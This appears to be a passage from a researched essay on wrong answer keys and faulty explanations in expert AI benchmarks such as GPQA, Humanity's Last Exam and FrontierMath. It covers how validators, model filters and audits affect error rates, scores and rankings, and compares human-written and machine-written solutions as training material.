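| Each matches a fifth, independently | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| Each matches half, independently | 83% | 88% | 92% |
| All match the same half | 83% | 79% | 75% |

In the last row, each additional validator makes the answer key worse by rejecting more of the sound questions but none of the textbook errors. After three validators, the key is no more reliable than it was before anyone checked it.

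In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) write the error in a label as β + ρ + σ, where β comes from the item itself, ρ from lasting traits of the annotator, such as expertise, and σ from momentary lapses, such as those from fatigue. Extra opinions tend to expose lapses and gaps in knowledge, because these vary between annotators. They may not expose errors that come from the item, because an item that misleads one competent person may also mislead the next.

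Agreement from a validator who trained elsewhere or uses another method is stronger evidence for an answer than agreement from someone in the question writer's own research group. At the frontier of a subject, there may be no such validator, because the few people who can answer the question have often read the same papers or worked together.

Agreement is also weaker evidence for a true-or-false verdict than for an open-ended answer. Two people who err independently will rarely arrive at the same wrong formula, so b is small for open-ended questions unless there is a common trap. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so two people who err will always agree. The specialists in *DeepFact* were right on about 61% of claims with a known verdict. If a = 0.6, b = 0.4, and 75% of the recorded verdicts are right, requiring two matches raises that share only to 87% and keeps 31 claims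 in 100.

### Rechecking GPQA Diamond

For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), new experts went through all 198 questions in GPQA's Diamond subset while preparing correct and deliberately flawed solutions. They disagreed with the original writers on seven, or 3.5%, and marked these as unreliable. On several of the seven, one of GPQA's own validators had already expressed doubt.

Up to 26% of the unfiltered set may be defective, so the filter seems to have removed most of the bad questions. The result is also not far from the 2% calculated above. It may be somewhat too low, because the new experts worked with solutions based on the writers' explanations, and people who have read an argument for an answer are less likely to question it.

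Statistical methods can find suspicious questions more cheaply. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for questions on which stronger models converge on an answer other than the recorded one. It flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed (3.6%), compared with 874 of 19,164 questions (4.6%) across all the benchmarks it covered. A cleverly written wrong option could produce the same pattern, so only a specialist can tell for which of the six, if any, the recorded answer is wrong.

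The best models now match almost the entire answer key. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, very close to the 96.5% of answers (191 of 198) that the new experts accepted. This may be a coincidence, since the score doesn't show which questions the model missed. But if many more reference answers than the other seven were wrong, Astra could only score this high by reproducing the question writers' mistakes. GPQA's organisers expected strong models to learn to do this, at least where the mistakes were predictable, and a model may also have seen the answers in training.

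For science questions with definite answers, then, the second premise is correct but less serious than it sounds. Two expert opinions are usually enough where one is not, provided that the validators are independent and the project can do without half of its questions.

### Physicians and matters of judgement

Experts find it harder to agree when the label is a judgement. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and grades models' replies against criteria that physicians wrote. To test the grading, physicians judged whether particular replies met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites the benchmark's own finding that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time. It also analyses 60,896 of these judgements, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed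 in 22.5% of the cases.

That leaves 77.5% of cases with a unanimous verdict. This isn't directly comparable with GPQA's 74%, because there were only two possible verdicts and physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. Two people who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would agree in 0.77² + 0.23², or 65%, of cases. The physicians' agreement was therefore only a little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

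Most of the variation in the physicians' verdicts (81.8%) depended on the particular case or on chance. Differences between the criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences between individual physicians for 2.4%. A few strict or careless physicians were not responsible for the disagreement, since removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

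Other physicians had labelled many of the conversations for uncertainty. Where information was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases. Where the medical facts themselves were uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. Physicians seem able to agree that a medical question is open, but they have more trouble when each has to guess what the patient left out. An organiser who wants more agreement should therefore add missing details to the question before hiring more experts, although Borgohain and Mariathas warn that these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

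Some of the remaining disagreement may come from physicians who would judge the same case differently a second time. No physician judged the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody knows how consistent each of them is. In an earlier study of breast biopsies, cited in the same analysis, pathologists who saw a borderline sample again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Disagreement as information

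Some researchers object to treating all disagreement between annotators as error. People with different experience may disagree about whether a remark is hateful, for example, and all have good reasons for their answers. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats the lasting differences between annotators as a pattern a model can learn. Chew and colleagues offer a test of whether a task behaves as if it had one true label or a separate one for each annotator.

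Frontier-level reasoning questions are meant to have one correct answer. If two physicists disagree about where the third mass in the physics question rests, at most one of them is right, and an answer key that recorded both opinions would be no use for marking. The part of this research that applies to such questions is its method for finding out why people disagree.

*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes *VariErr*, a dataset of about 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators labelled each pair and gave a one-sentence reason for every label, which produced 1,933 labels with reasons. Each annotator then judged whether each reason, including their own, supported its label. A label was probably a mistake if annotators rejected it after reading the reason for it. If they accepted the reasons for two different labels, the item probably has no single answer. *EVADE* (2025) uses model-written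 explanations for the same purpose, which saves labour but brings back the risk of shared mistakes.

A hard science question with a writer and two validators would need three explanations and nine verdicts. Writing the explanations would be most of the extra work, because validators often record little more than an answer. GPQA could identify a quarter of its mismatches as validators' mistakes only because those validators had written down what went wrong.

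## Wrong answer keys in expert-level benchmarks

Two specialists tried to solve each question in GPQA, and later checks cast doubt on only about 4% of the answers in its Diamond subset. Auditors have found far more errors in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, both designed to be harder. Selecting for difficulty may have raised the share of wrong answers, but the contrast could also have other causes, such as hurried checking.

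### How HLE chose its questions

Before a contributor submitted a question, HLE's platform tested it on several of the best models of 2024. Questions with images went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions went to those four models and two variants of o1. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess.

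Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed to answer about 13,000 questions correctly. After reviewers helped the writers improve their questions, 6,000 candidates remained. From these, the organisers and the reviewers they had trained approved the 2,500 public questions and a private set used to detect models that have learned the public answers.

No one except the writer had to solve the question at any of these stages. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify each explanation in full, because many questions were too specialised. Reviewers concentrated on whether a question followed the guidelines. After publishing the benchmark, the organisers invited the public to report errors and checked each report themselves, sometimes with the writer's help.

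The organisers had also run two audits before publication. In each, students from leading American universities worked through a sample of 200 questions in full. When a student objected to a question, the organisers, the writer and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. The first audit exposed some typical faults, such as open-ended wording and answers that depended on rounding, and the organisers removed or revised other questions that looked similar. The second audit, on a new sample, put the expert disagreement rate at 15.4%.

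A sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The auditors are a larger source of uncertainty. A student who lacks the expertise to judge a question may defer to its writer or miss an error that a specialist would notice, so the label error rate could well be higher than 15.4%.

### Two audits of the chemistry and biology questions

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, audited HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025. Its agent looked for published evidence on each answer, and independent specialists also took part (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence.

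FutureHouse itself puts the share of contradicted answers at 29 ± 3.7%. That margin doesn't account for the possibility that a contradicting paper is wrong or out of date. On the other hand, the audit may have missed errors in answers that no paper discusses.

One of the questions asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only five atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists think it too reactive to be called noble, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. The question's writer could reply that oganesson is in the same column of the periodic table as the other noble gases. A model that left oganesson out for any of FutureHouse's reasons would still be marked wrong.

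HLE's organisers responded with their own review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found disagreement on about 18%. Several experts examined each question, and its writer could answer their objections. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that showed the answer was right. If one dissenting expert had been enough to fault a question, the rate would have been 25%.

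Discussion therefore cleared about 7 of every 25 questions to which someone had objected. This is close to the share in GPQA, where validators acknowledged or described a mistake of their own in a quarter of the mismatches. The 25% objection rate is also close to FutureHouse's 29%, though just below its margin of error, and the two audits covered somewhat different questions. The two sides roughly agree on how often specialists object to these answers, and differ mainly on how many of the objections are right.

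The organisers give two other reasons why outsiders may be wrong to object. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, but some reviewers looked for a source that would settle the question without the options. Other questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which reviewers can't easily find in the literature. But reviewers also can't confirm an answer that rests on an experiment nobody else can look up. Question writers may also defend their questions too stubbornly, so 18% is probably closer to the bottom of the plausible range than to the middle.

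### HLE-Verified

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba re-examined all 2,500 public questions, and their adjudicators passed 668 unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams of specialists each proposed corrections, models proposed others, and the adjudicators chose among the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 undecided.

The 73% of HLE questions that did not pass unchanged include some whose answers may be correct. A question passed unchanged only if there was positive evidence that it was sound, and some of the revised questions had errors only in their explanations. The undecided questions partly reflect the limits of the project's expertise. The project attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and left questions undecided in subjects where correctness is harder to establish,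 such as the humanities.

Model scores give a better estimate of how many questions had a defect that affects marking. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after revision, and reported separate scores for the questions whose wording or answer they had changed. Apart from random variation between runs, only the changed questions can alter a model's score, so the overall gain should equal the gain on those questions multiplied by their share of the test. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the changed questions, which implies a share of 9.95/38.04, or 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

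So about a quarter of the text-only questions needed a change to the question or the answer. Some of these changes only fixed notation errors, which are common in the computer science questions and would not have made a correct answer look wrong. But some of the undecided questions presumably have wrong answers too.

One corrected answer was a plain mathematical error. The question concerned the dimension of H⁰(ℙⁿ, Ω¹(2)), a space of differential forms on n-dimensional projective space. A standard tool called the Euler sequence gives this dimension as

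(n + 1)² − (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 = n(n + 1)/2.

The formula in HLE's answer key disagreed with this, as the reviewers could confirm by checking small values of n. A graduate student in algebraic geometry could have found the error in a few minutes if asked to solve the question.

Another correction is easier to dispute. In speculative decoding, a fast "draft" model proposes the next piece of text and a slower "target" model accepts or rejects it. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model does both jobs. HLE's answer was less than 1, because a graphics chip uses different routines for the two jobs, and rounding makes their probabilities differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1. The algorithm accepts a proposal with probability min(1, P_target/P_draft), which is 1 when the two probabilities are equal.

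An engineer could defend the original answer, since the rounding differences are real. The question should have stated whether it was about the algorithm or a program running on a chip. The surprising answer probably helped the question pass the model filter, because a model using the formula would have answered 1.

### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, developed it with more than 60 mathematicians and with funding from OpenAI. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and made sure the answer was hard to guess. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

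The first sample problem Epoch published, about Artin's conjecture on primitive roots, contained a formula that made no sense as written. A reader pointed this out, and the problem's author thanked him but denied that the whole problem was nonsense. Readers could apparently guess what the author had meant, as with GPQA's question on Kraus operators.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but wanted people to check them thoroughly before it changed anything. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), released on 12 June, reports that Epoch then corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so 147 of the original 350 (42%) had errors. The figure is higher than in May, perhaps partly because it includes non-fatal errors.

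If the problems were about as faulty in 2024, the second reviewers found only about one error in eight. The comparison is rough because Epoch added problems after the first estimate. But a FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, and a reviewer who reads a solution without redoing it can easily overlook a missing case. The technology blog Digital Applied (2026) defends Epoch on similar grounds, saying that expert mathematics is hard to verify on this scale and that AI made the later audit possible.

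Epoch groups the problems by difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Epoch corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 (43%) and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4 (38%). There is no sign in these figures that errors rise with difficulty, but Tier 4 has only 50 problems, so the difference could easily be chance. Tier 4's writers or reviewers may also have been more careful, which would hide such an effect.

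### How a model filter concentrates errors

A filter that rejects questions models can solve can raise the share of questions with wrong recorded answers, even if writers make no more mistakes. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions and record a wrong answer for 50 of them. Models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, so the filter rejects 760 and keeps 190. The models never give the recorded answer to the other 50, because it is wrong, so the filter keeps them all. Of the 240 questions left, 50 have a wrong recorded answer, which is 21%, up from 5% before filtering.

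In general, if a share e of the submissions is wrong and models solve a share s of the sound ones, the wrong share after the filter is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s)).

If better models solve 95% of the sound questions, the filter keeps only about 48 of them along with the 50 that have wrong answer keys. The writers are just as careful as before, but 51% of the remaining answer keys are wrong because the filter has removed more of the sound questions.

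The table assumes that validators err independently and that 5% of answers start out wrong, so the initial odds of a wrong answer are 1 to 19. The filter multiplies these odds by 1/(1 − s), which is 5 when models solve 80% and 20 when they solve 95%. With the values used earlier, a validator matches a right answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so each match divides the odds by 4.

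| Sound questions that models solve | Wrong after the filter | Wrong after one validator matches | Wrong after two match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 21% | 6% | 2% |
| 95% | 51% | 21% | 6% |
| 99% | 84% | 57% | 25% |

Two validators are enough when models solve 80% of the sound questions. When models solve 99%, about 60 of the 1,000 submissions get through the filter, and both validators match the recorded answer on about 8. A quarter of those matched answers are still wrong. At 8 hours per submission, each question kept takes roughly 1,000 hours of writing, although writers who test rough versions first would need less.

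Applying the formula to HLE doesn't require knowing s, because the denominator is the share of attempts that pass the filter. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed, or 19%, so wrong answers were about 5.4 times as common among the questions that passed as among all attempts. If writers made a mistake in 3% of their attempts, about 16% of the questions that reached reviewers would have had a wrong answer, close to the 15.4% disagreement in the organisers' own audit. A mistake in 5% of attempts gives about 27%, close to the 26% of text-only questions that needed changes in HLE-Verified. Neither mistake rate would be surprising for people writing difficult questions in their spare time.

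These are estimates of what the filter could have done alone. Reviewers must have caught some of the errors among the 13,000 questions, so the writers must have made more mistakes than these estimates imply.

Many of the 70,000 attempts were probably revisions of earlier ones. The calculation still holds if revisions are no more likely to be wrong than first attempts, but that assumption is optimistic. A writer who keeps changing a question until every model fails will sometimes succeed by introducing an error. The organisers encouraged writers to adjust a question, for instance by adding answer choices, if a model got it right by faulty reasoning. This is good advice for a careful writer, but each adjustment is another chance to make a mistake.

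The result also doesn't depend on whether writers err mostly on the hardest questions, since the formula uses only the overall shares. It depends more on the assumption that models never match a wrong answer. If they match one in five, the filter rejects 10 of the 50 wrong answers in the example, and the wrong share falls from 21% to 17%. Models are most likely to match a wrong answer when it comes from a common misconception or a likely slip, so the filter tends to remove predictable errors and keep unusual ones, such as a miscopied exponent.

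The filter has much the same effect on questions with two defensible answers. It rejects such a question if the models choose the answer the writer recorded and keeps it if they choose the other. A filtered set will therefore have a higher proportion of ambiguous questions than the submissions did.

### Prizes and hurried review

FutureHouse blamed HLE's errors on its incentives. Prizes went only to questions the models failed, which rewarded writers for using tricks and obscure facts that are easy to get wrong. This incentive raises the error rate among submissions, and filtering for questions the models fail then multiplies it.

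The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. Such hurried review lets wrong answers through. If one specialist had solved each question and the organisers had kept only those where the specialist's answer matched the key, an error rate of 21% after the filter would have fallen to about 6%. But many of the 13,000 questions would have taken a specialist hours to solve, which is probably why the organisers didn't ask for this.

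FrontierMath suggests that model filters are not the only cause of wrong answer keys. The announcement by Besiroglu and colleagues describes peer review and a check against guessing but no model filter, and Epoch AI still found errors in 42% of the problems. The review did not seem careless, since mathematicians had checked each problem for correctness. The most likely explanation is that a long piece of mathematics has many places to make a mistake and takes a long time to check.

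GPQA's Diamond subset is evidence that a demanding selection rule need not produce a bad answer key. It includes only questions that most non-experts got wrong. Like a model filter, this rule favours questions whose recorded answer is wrong, because non-experts have no good reason to choose that answer. But two specialists had also tried each question, and the later checks found few doubtful answers.

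The third premise is therefore right about model filters, at least when only the writer solves the questions. The effect grows as the models improve. The evidence that difficulty itself causes errors is weaker, since FrontierMath's hardest tier was no worse than the others. An organiser who uses a stricter filter needs more validators, which raises the cost of each question.

### The highest score that means anything

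Errors in an answer key limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If 26% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that solves every question correctly will score 74%, and its developer may believe it still has a lot to learn.

David Rein, who led the work on GPQA, argues that once scores pass the rate at which experts agree with the question writers, a higher score no longer shows that a model is better at the subject. For HLE, where the organisers report 15.4% disagreement, that limit would be about 85%.

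Expert agreement is only a rough guide to the ceiling, because validators also make mistakes on sound questions. In the earlier example, 75% of the reference answers were right, but validators agreed with the writer on only 65% of questions. A model could therefore go from 65% to 75% by answering more questions correctly. Agreement can also overestimate the ceiling if validators and writers share a misconception.

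Rein allows an exception for predictable mistakes. In the physics question about two orbiting masses, a hurried writer might measure from the wrong point and record −R(1 − 7α/12). A model that had seen enough similar questions might learn when writers tend to make this mistake and give the wrong formula to match the key. Its score could then rise above the ceiling, but the gain would come from predicting writers' answers rather than from better physics.

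Seven models scored between 8% and 20% on faulty questions before Zhai and colleagues changed the questions' wording or answers. Some of these questions had only a defect in notation, so the recorded answer was already correct. In other cases, a model may have made the same mistake as the question's writer or seen the published answer during training.

After the revision, the same models scored between 43% and 52% on these questions, a gain of 30 to 40 percentage points. On the whole text-only test, the average gain was 7 to 10 points. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2%, so the corrections recovered about 13% of the 59.6 points it had originally lost. The other six models recovered between 11% and 15% of their losses. The errors corrected so far therefore don't explain most of the failures on HLE, although the undecided questions may account for more of them.

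These gains may be somewhat overstated. Models proposed some of the repairs, and although experts made the final decisions, an expert who can't settle a question may be inclined to accept an answer that several models agree on. If that answer is wrong, the revised key counts the models' shared mistake as correct. An independent audit of the 1,143 revised questions by specialists who could not see the models' answers would show how often this happened.

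The errors also made models look more overconfident than they were. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that models often gave wrong answers to HLE questions with high confidence, but some of those answers must have been right and marked wrong because of errors in the key. HLE measures calibration error, which is roughly the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues changed, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points after the revision. Across the whole test it fell from 45 to 36, so much of the overconfidence was real.

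### Whether rankings survive

A common reply is that developers mainly use benchmarks to compare models, and that wrong answers hurt every model about equally. This can be made precise. Let w be the share of wrong reference answers, q a model's accuracy on the sound questions, and g the rate at which it matches the wrong answers. Its score is

(1 − w)q + wg.

If two models have the same g, the one with the higher q always scores higher, but wrong answer keys shrink the gap between them. With a w of 26%, a real difference of 10 points in accuracy would appear as 7.4 points.

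HLE-Verified supports the reply. In its full results, the revision did not change the order of the seven models, except to separate two that had been tied. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, Claude Opus 4.6 second and GPT-5.2 third.

Some of the gaps between the models shrank, though, which would not happen if all the models had the same g. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 to 4.9 points, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking's lead over DeepSeek V3.2 from 5.1 to 1.8. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Someone who used the original scores to decide whether Gemini was worth a higher price would have overestimated its advantage.

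Comparisons between subjects are less reliable than comparisons between models because the answer-key errors are spread unevenly across subjects. The revision raised scores most in physics and in biology and medicine, where models had done especially badly on the faulty questions. A developer who looked only at the original results might have concluded that a model was weak in these subjects and spent money improving it, when wrong answer keys caused part of the low scores.

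The reply also fails if the questions are for training. A laboratory that wants to improve a model will pick questions the model can't yet solve, which is also a model filter. Suppose it starts with 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong reference answers, and drops each question once the model reliably gives the recorded answer. As the model improves, sound questions leave the set, while most of the wrong ones stay. By the time the model can solve 99% of the sound questions, 84% of the remaining questions have wrong reference answers, and the model earns reward on these only by giving the wrong answer.

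## Writing explanations as well as answers

The fourth premise is that sound explanations are harder to obtain than correct answers. In one sense this must be true, because a sound argument always leads to the correct answer to a well-posed question, but a faulty argument can lead there too. Any set of such questions therefore has at least as many correct answers as sound explanations. How much this matters depends on the size of the gap and on what the explanations are for.

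### What an explanation has to do

A good explanation states its assumptions, makes each step follow from the previous ones, and arrives at the reference answer. Another specialist should be able to check it without solving the problem from scratch.

For the physics question about two orbiting masses, the writer would have to say that the third mass is too light to disturb the other two, give the force equation, and show how the expansion produces 5/12. A writer who gave only the equation and the result would leave the checker to do the algebra, where sign errors are most likely.

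In their review of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), Zhai and colleagues list ten kinds of fault in explanations, compared with five in questions and four in answers. For example, an explanation may assume its own conclusion, apply a theorem where it doesn't hold, leave out a condition the argument needs, or obscure the argument with unnecessary steps.

Longer explanations are more likely to contain a mistake. If an expert gets each step right 97% of the time, a ten-step explanation is correct throughout 74% of the time, and a thirty-step explanation only 40%. The answers would be right more often, because some mistakes cancel out or don't affect the result.

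### A right answer from faulty steps

A student must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin. The four must include English and at least one mathematics course. How many choices are there? English is fixed, so the student picks three of the other five courses, which gives 10 combinations. One of them (history, art and Latin) has no mathematics, so the answer is 9.

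Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, print a solution by a Gemma model, one of Google's open models, that also gets 9. It adds up three cases:

1. English, algebra, geometry and one of the three remaining courses: 3 ways.
2. English, algebra, another mathematics course and one of the three remaining courses: 3 ways.
3. English, geometry, another mathematics course and one of the three remaining courses: 3 ways.

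There are only two mathematics courses, so all three cases describe the same 3 choices. The model counted each of them three times and missed the 6 choices that include only one mathematics course. Its total is right because the 6 extra counts cancel the 6 omissions. If the school also offered music, the correct answer would be 16, and the model's method would give 12.

A program that compares final answers would accept this solution. Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions with correct final answers from each of two models and judged four of one model's and two of the other's to be fundamentally flawed. Twenty solutions are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they show that the courses example was not an isolated case.

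### The explanations in Humanity's Last Exam

Most of the HLE items that did not pass Zhai and colleagues' first stage had a valid question, and about half had a valid answer, but invalid explanations outnumbered valid ones. The table shows the three subjects in which the specialists could reach a verdict on most explanations. Each figure is a share of the subject's items that did not pass, not of all its HLE questions.

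| Subject | Valid answer | Invalid explanation | Both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.6% | 65.9% | 25.5% |
| Biology and medicine | 58.6% | 66.4% | 25.0% |
| Chemistry | 67.3% | 70.3% | 37.6% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In chemistry, the shares of problem items with valid answers and with invalid explanations add up to 137.6%, so at least 37.6% of the problem items must have both. Checking only the answers to these items would not have revealed the faulty explanations.

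In other subjects the specialists often couldn't decide whether an explanation was valid. They marked 67% of the explanations in physics as uncertain, and about three-quarters of those in engineering and the humanities. They marked almost none of the engineering and humanities explanations as invalid, but that isn't evidence that the explanations were sound.

Faulty explanations are probably less common in HLE as a whole than among the problem items, because reviewers suspected something was wrong with those items. The overall share can't be calculated from these figures. A question could pass the first stage with a faulty explanation, since a benchmark scores only answers.

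In the revised questions, the most common fault in chemistry explanations (40.0% of faults) and computer science explanations (63.3%) was notation that changed the meaning or made the argument impossible to check. For example, 10³ becomes 103 if the superscript is lost. A program or a student may not correct this error, though a specialist may do so without noticing.

Zhai and colleagues describe missing information or missing intermediate steps as the most common fault in mathematics (40.1%) and in biology and medicine (45.0%). However, their numbering is inconsistent, and in their list of faults the same category number refers to steps that contradict established facts. The difference affects cost, because a writer can fill a gap by adding a line, but correcting a false step may require a new argument.

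One physics item shows how an explanation can expose a wrong answer. It concerned excitons, which are electrons paired with the holes they left behind in a material. The writer confused the energy that binds the pair with two other energies and got a negative value for the Rydberg energy, which sets the scale of the binding and has to be positive. In the corrected version, the binding energy is 2 electronvolts in the lowest state and 0.08 in the third, and the Rydberg energy is 0.5. These values fit the standard formula for an exciton confined to two dimensions, R/(n − ½)², since 0.5/0.25 = 2 and 0.5/6.25 = 0.08. A physicist who read the original explanation could have caught the error at the negative energy, but the answer might have looked plausible without the explanation.

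HLE's reviewers did not have to check each explanation in full, so HLE is not a fair test of how well experts can explain their answers. Contributors might have written much better explanations if they had known that someone would check every line, though they would also have taken longer.

### Why experts find this slow

Experts don't notice every step in their reasoning, such as the physicist's assumption that the third mass is light. They may not write every step down, so someone has to ask them for the missing ones.

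*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) describes how annotators can explain their professional judgement. The benchmark has 223 tasks from areas such as acquisitions, contract negotiation and clinical pharmacy. An annotator walks through each task and explains what they would notice first, which mistakes people usually make and what separates a senior person's response from a competent one. The project then sorts the explanation into fields, including the chain of reasoning, the most important insight and the likely wrong answer.

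In one task, a company receives an offer with a short deadline and a clause that forbids it to talk to other buyers. A junior analyst would calculate what the company is worth, while an experienced one would first ask why the buyer is in such a hurry, and suspect that the buyer thinks the price is too low. That suspicion comes so quickly to an experienced negotiator that they could easily leave it out of a written explanation. Models also tend to miss it. The best of the 16 models that Maloo tested, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the essential criteria on only 27.9% of tasks.

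The annotations total roughly 5,800 items, or 26 per task. If each item took five minutes, to pick an illustrative figure, making a few lines of reasoning fully explicit would take a little over two hours per task and cost about $325 at $150 an hour. Practitioners also reviewed the annotations to confirm that the reasoning was realistic, which is a weaker check than solving the task independently.

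Experts also tend to write a different argument from the one that led them to the answer. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* that people usually write up a solution after solving the problem, and often put the conclusion before the steps that support it. For example, a person may write that a triangle is equilateral and then justify it, whereas a model's trace tends to show that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are, and only then that the triangle is equilateral.

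A tidy explanation is often easier to check because it leaves out the failed attempts. But it doesn't show how anyone would find the argument, which is what a student or a model in training needs. To serve both purposes, a writer has to keep notes while solving the problem and then write up the solution twice.

### Free answers and expensive explanations

The cost of explanations is easiest to see when the answers are almost free. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to look at pictures of a physical field, such as the temperature across a metal plate, and write down the formula behind it. They chose each formula first and drew the pictures from it, which gave them 15,000 examples with answers certain to be right, but they produced reference explanations for only 1,500.

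A multi-stage pipeline, rather than people, wrote these 1,500 explanations. GPT-5 described the pictures, and Grok-4 condensed the reasoning into a consistent form. The first stages worked without the formula so that the description would rest on what was visible. Later stages used the formula to select the relevant clues and derive the numbers. A final check looked for unsupported claims and for places where the text simply gave away the answer.

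For the rest, Li and colleagues tried a cheaper method in which models imitated or rewrote the finished explanations for similar examples. The results contained invented visual clues, contradictions and gaps in the reasoning, which were hard to filter out. Machines could therefore write usable explanations only with a procedure that was too expensive for nine-tenths of the examples.

After training on the explanations, the model found the right form of formula 86% of the time, up from 62% before training. A version trained on answers alone found it only 5% of the time, but that comparison exaggerates the benefit of explanations, because the answers-only version often got stuck in repetitive loops without giving a valid formula.

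Newer methods make it easier to produce an explanation that merely looks right. *TraceForge* (2026) trains a generator on 10,000 conversations to write reasoning traces that lead to a given answer and imitate the style of a particular model family. A second model estimated the probability that the family had written each trace, averaging 66% for genuine traces and 54% for generated ones. The paper notes that this measures whether the traces seem authentic, not whether the reasoning is correct. If the given answer is wrong, the reasoning must contain an error, and natural-sounding writing will make that error harder to find.

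### Training on human and machine solutions

Human-written explanations may no longer be the best training material, however good they are. Two recent experiments compared the results of training the same model on human-written and model-written solutions.

Du and colleagues started with 50 competition mathematics problems. Volunteers who had competed in such contests wrote detailed solutions and revised them through four versions. QwQ, an early reasoning model, attempted each problem 512 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution to each. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B, which had not been trained to reason at length, separately on the human solutions and on QwQ's, and tested it on 256 other competition problems.

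When trained on the human solutions, the model solved between 3.9% and 5.5% of the test problems on an average attempt. When trained on QwQ's solutions, it solved 19.3%, and when trained on only 20 of them, it solved 17.1%. Putting those 20 in the prompt instead of training on them gave 5.4%, about the same as training on the human solutions.

Chandra and colleagues used smaller models and larger sets, with up to 7,500 solutions for MATH (competition problems), 594 for GSM8K (school word problems), and 354 for MBPP (short programming tasks). A larger Gemma model wrote the machine solutions and also paraphrased human solutions. The researchers separated the machine solutions with correct answers from those with wrong ones. The table shows test scores from both experiments.

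| Model and test | Human | Machine, right answers | Machine, wrong answers | Human, reworked by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, competition problems | 4–6% | 19% | 21% | 8–10% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17% | 23% | 19% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH | 30% | 34% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29% | 38% | 40% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22% | 29% | 26% | 28% |

Machine solutions beat unedited human ones in every row, even when all the machine solutions ended in wrong answers. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because solutions with a wrong answer often contain mostly valid steps, and because machine solutions resemble what the model would write itself, so it can learn the reasoning without also learning an unfamiliar style.

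The paraphrases support the second reason because they changed the wording but kept the argument. *Hint Tuning* (2026) also supports it, since its models learned more from their own traces than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Similarity may also have helped in the work by Du and colleagues, since QwQ belongs to the same family as the model they trained.

Correctness still matters. Chandra and colleagues also mixed in solutions with thoroughly bad reasoning, such as invented formulas. When a quarter of the MATH solutions had such reasoning, Gemma-2-2B scored 18%, about the same as with human solutions. It scored 14% when half of them did and 8% when all of them did.

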